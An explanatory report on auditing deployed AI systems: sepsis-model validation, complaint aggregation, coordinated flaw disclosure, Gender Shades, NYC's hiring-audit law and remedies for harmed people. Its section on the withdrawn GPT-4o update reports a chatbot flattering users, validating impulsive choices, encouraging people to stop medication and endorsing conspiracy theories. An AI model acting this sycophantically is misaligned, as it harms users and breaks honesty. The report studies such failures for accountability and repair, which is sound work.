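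Hospital data can also make a model look better than it is. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens suggests that some of the sepsis model's inputs reflect a clinician's existing suspicion. Patients don't usually get blood cultures and antibiotics until they show symptoms, so predictions based on those orders may partly reflect what the doctor already thinks.

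### Missed cases and harmed patients

The hospital could look up the names of the 1,709 patients whose sepsis the model missed. But it can't assume that the model harmed them all, because doctors could recognize sepsis without an alert. In 183 cases, or 7% of the total, the model flagged a patient with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics in time. Even if both the model and the staff missed a patient's sepsis, it would be hard to know whether an alert would have changed anything.

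To estimate harm, researchers have to compare patients treated with and without the alerts. Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* describes an independent study that linked Epic's warnings to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. This doesn't contradict the Michigan audit, which measured how well the scores identified patients with sepsis, not how patients fared when staff received the warnings. Even an inaccurate alarm can help some patients if it leads a nurse to check on them sooner.

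Results from one hospital may not hold at another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65, but nearly all the variation between their results reflected real differences rather than chance.

Hospitals at least learn what happens to nearly everyone they treat. The employer with the hiring tool learns how well the 320 people it selected perform, but nothing about the 1,680 it rejected. If the tool wrongly rejects good candidates, the employer's performance data can't show it, because those candidates never worked there.

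### What Epic changed

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international definition of the condition, and replaces the old formula with a different kind of model that hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that development began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan audit appeared, so the audit did not start this work.

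Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They kept the old version running in the background to compare the two on the same patients. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the health system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. These figures count each visit once. When the researchers judged every score separately, by whether sepsis followed at any point in the stay, the new version's AUC fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

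Epic said in August 2025 that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

Users' complaints can reveal harm that neither tests nor records were designed to detect. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

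OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic model. Its standard tests generally looked good. In an *A/B test*, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, those users seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

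Users' ratings may also have helped cause the problem. The update trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

After the release, users complained online. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes posts about ChatGPT encouraging people to stop taking their medication and endorsing conspiracy theories. OpenAI says it spent the weekend monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Dai and colleagues call the users' feedback essential, but OpenAI doesn't say in its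 account how much that feedback mattered compared with the company's own data.

Ratings and complaints gave opposite results because they measure different things. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer. A user who wanted to stop taking a medicine may be pleased when the chatbot agrees, and may be harmed as a result. People who complain explain what went wrong, often after they have had time to think about the answer or have seen it affect a relative.

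But complaints on social media draw attention to some faults more than others. Sycophancy affected many kinds of user, and screenshots of it were easy to make and often funny. Dai and colleagues contrast it with Reddit accounts of severe mental health crises, some lasting weeks, that seemed to involve ChatGPT. They found no OpenAI post that explicitly addressed these crises. They think this was mainly because the problem was harder to fix, but also suspect that individual stories on Reddit put less pressure on the company than thousands of likes and reposts on Twitter.

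Counting posts is also a poor way to count victims, because some users provoked the bad answers on purpose to show they could. Rare faults may attract no attention. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A fault affecting one in 10,000 of them would reach 50,000 people, most of whom would never hear of one another.

### Combining individual reports

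*Aggregated individual reporting* is a way of finding patterns in reports without relying on any of them going viral. The organisation that runs it could be the operator, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out the statistics for finding groups that a system harms more than others. Put together with the 2026 paper, the method runs as follows:

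1. Choose one system and decide who may report on it. For a chatbot, this could include users' families as well as users.
2. Collect reports of particular experiences, along with the details needed to compare groups, such as age or sex.
3. Find out what share of all the system's users each group makes up.
4. Decide how much more readily any group might report, and set a threshold that allows for it.
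5. As each report arrives, test whether any group's share of the reports has passed the threshold, correcting for the number of groups and for the repeated checks.
6. When a group passes it, act on the result, for example by investigating further, withdrawing an update or preparing a legal case.

Collecting complaints without the later steps achieves much less. The U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints about banks to the banks, which have to respond. This may help the people who complained. Academics have also found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from analysing them together. By contrast, U.S. health agencies look for patterns in reports of vaccine side effects, and have discovered several side effects that way.

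In their 2025 paper, Dai and colleagues tested their method on those vaccine reports. Doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, soon after COVID-19 vaccination began, but only later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. The researchers ran the reports through their test in order of arrival, comparing 29 groups by age and sex. To allow for false reports, they set the threshold at twice a group's share of vaccinated people. One version, a betting test like Zhou and colleagues', flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports.

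The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They also had to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated, because the official figures were broken down by age and by sex, but not by both together.

### Allowing for who reports

Suppose a health chatbot receives 200 reports of harmful advice. People over 65 make up 20% of its users, so they would file about 40 of the reports if they were harmed and reported harm at the same rates as everyone else. They file 70. Chance alone would almost never produce so large a gap, but it could arise because older users are harmed more often, because they are more likely to report harm, or both.

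But older users may be more likely to report a bad experience. If they have bad experiences at the same rate as other users but are twice as likely to report them, their 20% of users would file 40 reports for every 80 from everyone else. That is one third of all reports, or about 67 of the 200. Chance alone would raise the count to 70 or more about a third of the time, so the 70 reports would be no evidence of extra harm.

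The table shows what 70 reports would imply under different assumptions.

| Older users' readiness to report, compared with others | Reports expected from them if harm were equal | Their rate of harm, compared with others, if they file 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as ready | 22 | 4.3 times |
| Equally ready | 40 | 2.2 times |
| 1.5 times as ready | 55 | 1.4 times |
| Twice as ready | 67 | 1.1 times |
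| Three times as ready | 86 | 0.7 times |

The 200 reports can't show which row is right, so Dai and colleagues calculate a minimum rate of harm. They divide a group's over-representation in the reports by the most that its members might over-report, compared with the average user. In their example, a group files at least 1.75 times as many reports as its share of users would predict, and its members report harm at most 1.25 times as readily as the average user. The group therefore suffers harm at a rate at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4, times the average.

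The older users' 70 reports are 1.75 times the expected 40, but with only 200 reports in total, some of the excess could be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval for their share of reports runs from about 28% to 42%, or 1.4 to 2.1 times their share of users. Dividing 1.4 by 1.25 gives only about 1.1. An organisation that checked the total after every report would need a wider interval.

The administrator could learn more by asking a random sample of users how often they use the chatbot, whether it has given them harmful advice, and whether they reported it. If older users hold twice as many conversations as others, they will receive twice as many bad answers and file about 67 reports, even if each conversation is equally safe. In that case they suffer more harm, although the chatbot doesn't treat them worse.

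Unlike a test query, a report comes from an actual person, whom someone could contact. But reports miss people who didn't know they could report, found it too much trouble, or never realized that something had gone wrong. A woman rejected by the hiring tool sees only her own rejection, so she has little reason to complain. People can also file false reports to damage a company. Dai and colleagues accept that these problems are serious, and as of June 2026 they knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

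### Incident databases

Several public databases collect cases in which AI has caused harm. They help auditors learn what kinds of failure have occurred, and so what to test for. But an entry usually describes a news event rather than one person's experience. For example, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) in the AI Incident Database is a copy of a Becker's article, filed under a single incident for Epic's sepsis model. Thousands of missed cases at hundreds of hospitals may therefore count as one incident, just as a single offensive chatbot reply would.

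The number of entries in these incident databases reflects what journalists cover more than how often systems fail. The OECD's monitor, for example, gathers its incidents from news headlines around the world. None of the databases records how many people used a system without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Failures that attract no attention are likely to be missing. The Pew Charitable Trusts pointed out that the United States did not require central reporting when faulty AI led to inappropriate patient care.

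### Evidence from court cases

In a U.S. lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other before trial, a process called *discovery*. It can give claimants decision records, internal test results and emails that an operator would be unlikely to give an outside researcher. Unlike an audit of outputs, it can also show what the operator knew and when. An operator that destroys or falsifies records during a case risks penalties, but claimants can't obtain records that were never kept.

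A claimant needs enough evidence to bring a case before a court will make the company disclose more. Dai and colleagues note that lawsuits over algorithmic discrimination often start with one person's experience and proceed as class actions on behalf of many. Few people have evidence as good as the iTutorGroup applicant's two applications, and most rejected applicants have only the rejection itself. If 70 of them reported their rejections to the same place, a lawyer might find a pattern on which to base a case.

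Even successful claimants may not be able to share what they find. Courts often allow companies to keep disclosed documents confidential, and many cases settle before trial, so evidence of who else was affected can remain with the lawyers.

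## Getting a fault corrected

Someone with evidence of a fault, whether from tests, records or a court case, still has to get it to people who can change the system. Over about 30 years, computer security researchers and software companies have developed a procedure for this called *coordinated disclosure*. The finder tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the fault, and then publishes. The alternative is to publish immediately, so that the company and everyone else learn of the fault at the same time.

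### From private report to retest

Suppose an auditor has sent the hiring tool paired applications and found that it selects women less often than otherwise identical men. A coordinated disclosure would go like this:

1. Write a report that a stranger could use to repeat the test. Give the exact inputs, the dates, the product version if it shows one, and the number of answers behind each figure.
2. Send the report privately to everyone who can act. The employer can stop relying on the tool's scores, while only the vendor can change the tool.
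3. Name a publication date, usually 90 days away, and say what would justify an extension.
4. Save the operator's response, including any reason it gives for disagreeing.
5. Publish on that date with the response, even if the operator has done nothing.
6. Retest the system after the operator says it has corrected the fault, and publish that result too.

The operator may reply that there is no fault. In ordinary software, an intruder either gets in or doesn't. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *FLARE-AI* that AI models have no such clear line between working and broken, because their behaviour is probabilistic. Customers often can't see which version of a hosted product they are using, and it may be impossible to reproduce a fault once the operator has changed something. The operator's engineers could therefore try a reported prompt five times, get five good answers and close the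 case. A report of 3 bad answers in 20 attempts on 4 May is much harder to dismiss this way.

Some disagreements over reported flaws need a third party to settle them. At a 2024 event at the DEF CON hacker conference, participants looked for flaws in a model whose documentation stated what it was meant to do. They had to submit statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. An auditor who reports a fault to a hiring software vendor has no such panel to appeal to.

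### When to publish at once

Waiting to publish is most justified when publication would help an attacker. Criminals can use a working method of getting bomb-making instructions from a chatbot as soon as it is published, and ordinary users can do nothing to protect themselves from it. Waiting also gives the operator a chance to point out mistakes in the test. If Vohra and Ravikiran had published the apparent bias against Black-sounding names before finding that mismatched applications had caused it, they would have wrongly accused the models.

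Promising to publish a report eventually is as important as delaying its publication. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that software companies fix flaws much faster when outsiders disclose them. An operator has less reason to hurry if the report stays private indefinitely.

But the fault keeps harming people during the delay. If the hiring tool causes about 80 women to lose an interview each year, about 20 more will lose one during a 90-day wait. Keeping the fault secret doesn't protect them, because no attacker can exploit the knowledge that the tool marks women down. Publishing it on the first day would help them only if it persuaded the employer to stop using the tool, since applicants can rarely choose how an employer screens them.

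Patients can make better use of a warning. Someone who learns that a health chatbot underestimates how serious asthma attacks are can ignore its advice and go to hospital. In such a case the finder can publish the warning at once and withhold any details that would help an attacker. The decision to publish therefore depends on whether users or attackers could do more with the information, and the finder can often tell users what they need to know without helping attackers.

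### The 2025 proposals and a common reporting form

In 2025, Longpre and other colleagues proposed three changes to the reporting of flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard report and follow agreed rules of engagement. Companies would accept reports of a broad range of flaws, not just security holes, and promise the kind of legal protection described in the section on permission. Coordination centres would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

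The centres are needed because several companies' models often share a flaw, and a developer that learns of it has little reason to warn its competitors. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes how a centre could tag reports so that organisations can subscribe to the relevant ones. Meta might subscribe to all reports tagged with the name of a Llama model, and a government agency to all those tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

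The 2026 paper shows how far existing channels were from this. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases:

- Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that the channels existed, and some developers had two or three email addresses for different kinds of report.
- The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Most recorded only the model's name, although developers said they also needed the version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.
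- Only three systems allowed anonymous reports.
- Eight coordinated with other organisations, but there was little evidence that AI developers published reports or shared them with competitors.
- Few gave any guidance on child sexual abuse material, which a tester may break the law merely by keeping or submitting as evidence.

They conclude that AI flaw reporting is decades behind software security. Their remedy is FLARE-AI, an open-source form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities. Otherwise, it produces a report that the finder can download or send in one step to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases.

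The design drew on advice from 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, but nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more or faster fixes. The form also only helps deliver reports. A small vendor of hiring software is unlikely to be among the recipients, and a company that receives a report can still ignore it.

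### Naming companies: Gender Shades

Publication can put pressure on a company that would ignore a private report. The best-known evidence comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. *Gender Shades* tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, the maker of Face++, and compared results by sex and skin type together. The highest error rate among the products was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

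This did not show in the overall accuracies, which Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* gives as 87.9% for IBM, 90% for Face++ and 93.7% for Microsoft. Buolamwini noted that these "seem ok". She also told the companies what she had found.

All three released new versions within seven months. In August 2018 a follow-up, which *Saving Face* (2020) calls the Actionable Auditing study, tested them again on the same photographs. It also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table shows the share of faces each product got wrong.

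| Company | Named in the first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | All faces, first audit | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

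Microsoft and Face++ cut their errors on darker-skinned women by about nine tenths, and IBM cut its errors by half. All three competitors quickly improved most on the group that the audit had singled out. That is hard to explain without the audit, although that group also had the most room for improvement.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is much weaker evidence because nobody tested them the first time, so Kairos's 22.5% might be a large improvement or none at all. The gap between Kairos and IBM is also smaller than the gap between IBM and Microsoft, so a company's own efforts may matter more than whether an audit named it. Kairos also responded publicly to the audit, writing that face recognition companies had a responsibility to act on the findings. If that led Kairos to improve its product, the audit achieved more than the table shows.

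The study also can't separate the effect of being named from that of other events in those months, such as news coverage, customers' questions and updates the companies had already planned. A stronger design would have tested all five companies both times and used new photographs the second time, in case the companies had tuned their products to the old ones.

### When publication changes less

*Saving Face* partly addresses the worry that the improvement was confined to the photographs in the original test. On a different set, CelebSET, companies that had been publicly audited again showed smaller gaps than those that had not.

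The correction may have been limited to the audited task, however. *Saving Face* tested face analysis software on other tasks besides guessing a person's sex. By then, Amazon and Microsoft had both been publicly audited and had released updated products. Both companies' smallest gaps between groups were in guessing sex, the one task on which auditors had publicly criticized them. *Saving Face* suggests that outside audits may give companies a reason to fix only what the audits measure.

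The University of Michigan's later audit of Epic's sepsis model seems to have changed little. Epic had begun work on a replacement before the audit was published, and four years after publication more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old version. Microsoft could update a hosted product for all its customers at once, but hospitals had to adopt Epic's new model one by one. In such cases, an auditor who wants a fault corrected has to reach the customers as well as the company.

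Correction also tends to be slower once a system is in use. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) warn in *Can AI be Auditable?* that when an outside audit happens after release, the harm can continue for a long time before it is remedied. Red-teaming has a similar weakness when it is the last check before launch.

### A duty to audit without a duty to act

Outsiders published audits of face recognition systems when the companies published none. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, instead requires employers to publish bias audits of their own hiring tools. These audits cover sex and race but not age or disability.

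The law requires a yearly independent audit, a published summary, and notice to candidates that the employer uses such a tool. The audit must report each group's impact ratio. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the audit counts how many people in each group scored above the median. Cen and Alur list a penalty of up to $1,500 for each violation.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. If the hiring tool in this report's example were used in New York, the employer could publish a ratio of 0.60, change nothing, and still fully comply with the law. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, but someone would have to bring a case under them.

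#### How many employers complied

Nobody can give a true compliance rate, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Every attempt to count audits has found very few:

- In the law's first six months, employers published only nineteen audits, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).
- In a study that Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, discuss, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.
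- Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year themselves. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, from about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest U.S. companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants.

An employer without an audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. The students' study called this *null compliance*, because failing to find an audit doesn't show which explanation is right. The law also puts cautious employers at a disadvantage, since one that admits to using a covered tool has to pay for an audit and publish the results, while one that decides it isn't covered publishes nothing and attracts little attention.

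Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio that fell short of the four-fifths rule. All the low ratios involved race, or race and sex together. The students' study found that 96% of the ratios in its audits were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because the study's 13 audit reports contained 386 ratios, so a report could have one low ratio among many acceptable ones.

The published figures are also poor evidence about the tools. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If those applicants had all belonged to one group and all been rejected, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they had instead been spread across groups in the same proportions as other applicants, 28% could still have been below 0.8. Some audits used invented data that had little to do with the tool, including scores from a random number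 generator. A tool can also treat groups alike at the median but very differently among the top 5%, who may be the only people an employer interviews.

Gerchick and colleagues struggled to find and keep the audits. The city had no central collection, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, even though an audit is valid for just one year.

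#### What the Comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective" at enforcing the law, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

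In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt summarize the other findings: inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records, little enforcement on the department's own initiative, and inadequate review of bias audits. They add that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt (2026) were still pointing employers to the "significant enforcement gaps" identified in the state's review.

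Better enforcement of Local Law 144 would produce more audits, but would not require any employer to correct a tool. An employer that has published a poor result has already met the law's requirements, so it can disclose a fault instead of correcting it. Xiao and colleagues describe the critics' view that organisations can comply in form but not in substance, by publishing superficial results or by adding a human reviewer to the process.

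Gender Shades suggests why publication put so little pressure on these employers. Buolamwini and Gebru gave three rival products the same test and published the results side by side, so the worst one was obvious. New York's audits are scattered across company websites, use different data and often pool several employers' records. An applicant can't use them to tell which employer's tool is fairest, and a journalist can't easily rank the tools.

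The law is easier to defend than this record suggests, because a published ratio could give a lawyer grounds for a discrimination claim that no single applicant could have supported, and the city could later add a duty to act. Illinois has taken a more direct approach. Cunningham and Witt report that since January 2026 its Human Rights Act has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use. An Illinois employer can't satisfy the ban by publishing its results, but the state doesn't require an audit, so someone still has to discover the discrimination.

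### How a correction fails

An operator can act on a finding and still leave the fault in place, most simply by fixing only the inputs that the auditor reported. A vendor that receives 100 pairs of applications could train its tool to treat the two applications in each pair equally and leave other women no better off. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers naturally work on the examples they have.

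An operator can also put a filter in front of the fault. The clinic in the red-teaming example planned to do this by showing emergency advice whenever a message mentioned the chest. A patient who writes "there's a weight on me and my arm is numb" could still be told to wait, while one asking about a chest X-ray would see a pointless warning. A filter may still be the quickest correction available, and it works well if it catches the inputs that trigger the fault in actual use.

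A correction can shift the fault to another group or another stage of hiring. The hiring tool's vendor could equalize selection rates for men and women by marking down older applicants of both sexes, or the tool could select women fairly and then rank them lower in the list managers see. The impact ratio can also improve without helping anyone. If the tool selected 120 men instead of 200, the ratio would rise from 0.60 to 1.00, but no more women would get interviews.

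Withdrawing a faulty product stops the harm for as long as the product stays withdrawn. Verma and colleagues recount that Twitter confirmed bias in its automatic picture-cropping algorithm and then mostly withdrew it. But a withdrawn product can return under another name or inside another product, after the people who found the fault have moved on. Published audits may not reveal this. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell whether some tools had changed between 2023 and 2024, because the reports gave no version number.

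### A retest that would catch each failure

To retest a fault well, an auditor has to prepare before first reporting it. Suppose the auditor of the clinic's chatbot has found 3 bad answers in 20 messages about chest pain, or 15%. The auditor writes 400 different messages of the same kind, picks 100 at random to test and report, and keeps the other 300 secret. The auditor should not send those 300 to the chatbot until the retest, because the clinic could find them in its logs. Because the 100 were picked at random, their failure rate is a rough estimate of what the other 300 would have produced at the same time.

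The auditor also prepares messages whose answers should not change after the correction, such as questions about other symptoms and ordinary requests for appointments, and tests some of them at the start. The auditor should use the report to ask for written permission to retest, because an operator can withdraw its cooperation later, as OpenAI in effect did when it banned the attack that had exposed ChatGPT's training data.

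After the operator announces a correction, each failure has its own check:

| Failed correction | What to send | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reported inputs are fixed | The 100 reported messages and the 300 reserved ones | The reported messages pass and the reserved ones fail |
| A filter hides the fault | The same symptoms in everyday words, with spelling mistakes, in other languages and spread over several messages | Obvious wording passes and other wording fails |
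| The fault has moved | Other symptoms and groups of patients, and ordinary requests | Failures that were absent before the correction |
| The product returns after withdrawal | New messages at every relaunch or change of version, including products under a new name | The old fault reappears |

If the fault had not been corrected, about 45 of the 300 reserved messages should still fail. If none do, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate for messages like these.

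For the hiring tool, the auditor has to compare the selection rates as well as their ratio, to see whether the vendor raised the ratio merely by rejecting more men. Sample size also matters. Suppose a retest with 1,000 applications from each sex finds that the tool selects 20% of men and 19% of women. The true gap could still be as large as about 4.5 points, more than half of the original 8, so the auditor should report the range of possible gaps rather than announce that the tool is fixed.

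A product can also appear to have been corrected by chance. If an auditor tests 20 products and reports the worst, that product will usually do better when retested, because bad luck probably contributed to its first result. Testing a similar product on both dates, one whose operator received no report, shows how much improvement to expect without any correction. Gender Shades lacked this comparison for Amazon and Kairos.

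The auditor needs new reserved messages for each round. The check after a relaunch is the easiest to forget because it may come years later. The auditor can make this less likely by giving the test materials to someone with a lasting interest in the product, such as a regulator or a customer that would have to decide whether to buy it again.

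## Why testing seldom leads to repair for the people harmed

A retest can show that a hiring tool now treats women fairly, but it doesn't help the women the tool rejected the year before. Most of them will never learn that anything went wrong. Xiao and colleagues counted how often people harmed by AI systems received any remedy.

### What followed 1,060 incidents

They took all 1,060 complete entries from before December 2024 in AIAAIC, a public, volunteer-run repository of incidents involving AI and automation. In 671 of these, somebody had done more than issue a statement, and they used a random 200 of the 671 to draw up a list of ten kinds of response. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to identify which responses had occurred and who had made them, based on the summary and linked news articles for every incident.

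The ten responses fall under four goals. *Acknowledgment* means bringing a harm to light, and *attribution* means establishing who is responsible. *Remedy* means punishing those responsible or compensating the people harmed. *Reform* means changing products or rules so that the harm does not recur. An incident can count under several goals.

| Goal | Share of incidents | Responses, with number of incidents |
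|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | 54% | Statements by those responsible (541), public outcry (95) |
| Attribution | 47% | Investigations (357), legal action (176) |
| Remedy | 15% | Fines, charges, bans and dismissals (114), compensation (65) |
| Reform | 28% | Removal of content or recall of a product (121), redesign (112), change of law or policy (79), permanent withdrawal (47) |

Compensation followed 6% of incidents. AI companies issued statements in 489 incidents and paid compensation in 53.

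The 15% for remedy overstates how common repair was, because it includes fines, which generally go to the state. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, fined TikTok €750,000 for not having a privacy notice in Dutch. A consumer organisation had to bring its own claim, for €1.5 billion, on behalf of the users. But the statements include some apologies, which Xiao and colleagues did not count separately from denials and excuses. Taking down a harmful image can also help the person in it. Some kind of repair therefore probably followed more than 6% of incidents, but nobody knows how many more.

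The figures for reform are not entirely consistent. Xiao and colleagues discuss content removal as a remedy but list it in their table as a reform. The 28% figure for reform must include removals, because the other three reforms add up to at most 238 incidents, or 22%. They later give 22% as the share of incidents with structural change. This may be the same figure without removals, although they name product recalls as an example of structural change.

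To check GPT-4 Turbo's coding, three researchers coded 200 incidents themselves, 20 for each kind of response. The model's coding matched theirs 87% of the time on what had happened and 79% on who had done it. For compensation, it got four of the 20 wrong, and Xiao and colleagues don't report whether it missed payments or recorded ones that were never made. Even if it missed as many payments as it found, compensation would have followed only about 12% of incidents.

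AIAAIC relies mostly on news reports, so it contains too many famous cases and misses private settlements. Many lawsuits were also unresolved when the study ended. The missing settlements and unresolved lawsuits make compensation look rarer than it is. Leaving out harms that no journalist heard about has the opposite effect, because the people who suffered them are the least likely to have received anything.

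Auditors and oversight boards appear in 0.8% of the incidents, or about eight, and only as investigators. Regulators investigated in 220 incidents and the media in 77. The figure for auditors is uncertain, because the model's labels for who had investigated matched the researchers' only 65% of the time. It leaves out company audits, which count as the company's own investigations, and most university research, which has a separate category. Audits that prevented harm are also missing, because they left no incident to record.

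Xiao and colleagues took their claim that auditing and red-teaming aim at prevention from earlier literature and did not measure it. They also did not compare what happened after audits with what happened after other kinds of discovery, and eight incidents would have been too few for that comparison. Their count shows that people harmed by AI seldom get compensation, however the harm is discovered, but it does not show that testing is the reason.

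### Three ideas of justice

Xiao and colleagues draw on three traditions to judge whether a response to harm is good enough. *Punitive justice* requires that those responsible face consequences in proportion to the harm. *Restorative justice* starts from the needs of the people harmed and relies on apology, dialogue, support and restitution. *Transformative justice* aims to change the conditions that allowed the harm.

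Under the punitive tradition, fining the employer that used the hiring tool would be enough, even if no applicant ever heard about the fine. Restorative justice would require the employer to find the rejected women, listen to them and make amends. Transformative justice would involve examining why employers buy tools they can't inspect.

Xiao and colleagues find that only about one incident in ten led to punishment, mostly under older laws such as those on privacy and copyright. They also find that few responses to past harm gave the people affected any say, and that most structural changes stayed within one organisation.

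The traditions can also conflict. A company that expects a fine has a reason not to apologise, because a court may treat the apology as an admission. Scrapping a faulty tool protects future applicants but may destroy the only means of working out whom the tool harmed.

### From a group to a person

Many tests use invented inputs, which harm no one, so an outsider with only a customer account can't name anyone to compensate. Even when auditors work from real records, as most of those under New York's hiring law are supposed to, their published summaries give only ratios between groups and don't identify the people harmed.

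Selection rates can be used to estimate how many people a tool harmed, but not to identify them. Suppose that 10,000 people from group B apply to a large employer, and its tool selects 24% of them for interviews, compared with 30% of equally qualified applicants from group A. At group A's rate, the tool would have selected 3,000 people from group B instead of 2,400, so about 600 lost an interview. The tool rejected 7,600 people from group B, and on these figures alone, each of them has about an 8% chance (600 in 7,600) of being one of the 600.

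Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. If the 7,600 sued separately with no other evidence, each would fall far short of that standard, even though the tool had certainly kept several hundred of them from getting an interview.

The figure of 600 is also correct only if the employer would have held 600 more interviews. If it had only 5,400 interview places and equal numbers applied from each group, a fair tool would have selected 27% of both groups. In that case, 300 people in group B lost out, and the chance that a rejected applicant from group B was one of them falls to about 4%.

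More information can make these odds much more precise. Suppose the tool marked down everyone in group B by the same number of points. If the employer kept the scores, the 600 are the highest-scoring people the tool rejected. If it kept only the applications, an auditor could resubmit each of the 7,600, changing only the sign of group membership, such as the name. An applicant whom the tool rejects under one name and accepts under the other lost the interview because of the name.

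This is the paired test from earlier sections, run on real applications. It requires the employer's file and the version of the tool that made the decisions, but not access to the model's internals. It would miss people whom the tool marked down for something correlated with group membership, such as a career break. A court or a settlement can also require the employer to show that a particular applicant would have failed anyway.

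So the 8% reflects what the auditor doesn't know. With the right records, the figure would rise close to 100% for some applicants and fall to zero for others. The iTutorGroup case didn't need this work, because everyone the age limit excluded was rejected because of age.

### What testers are hired to do

The people who have the records rarely ask auditors to use them to help the people harmed. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes what companies want from red-teaming. Business customers want chatbots that don't make things up, and the first developer to supply reliable ones could capture the market. Smaller firms may hire outside testers because they worry about liability or future regulation. These aims all concern the product's future behavior. The essay is by researchers at Microsoft, which runs a well-known red team, and they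 present it as observations rather than an empirical study.

Advice to testers has the same emphasis. Feffer and colleagues wrote a list of questions to guide red-teaming. After the exercise, a team should ask who will see the report, what the work cost, how to reduce the risks it found and who will be in charge of doing so. The list doesn't cover whether a fault has already hurt anyone, or who will tell them. That omission is reasonable for a model that nobody has used yet, but a list for products on sale should include a question about people already harmed.

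Testing by academics and journalists also seldom leads to repair, though they often work without a client, so commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, tested face analysis software without being hired to, and nobody traced the people whom the faulty versions had misclassified. Outside researchers usually lack the records to trace these people, and they can publish a finding about a system without doing so.

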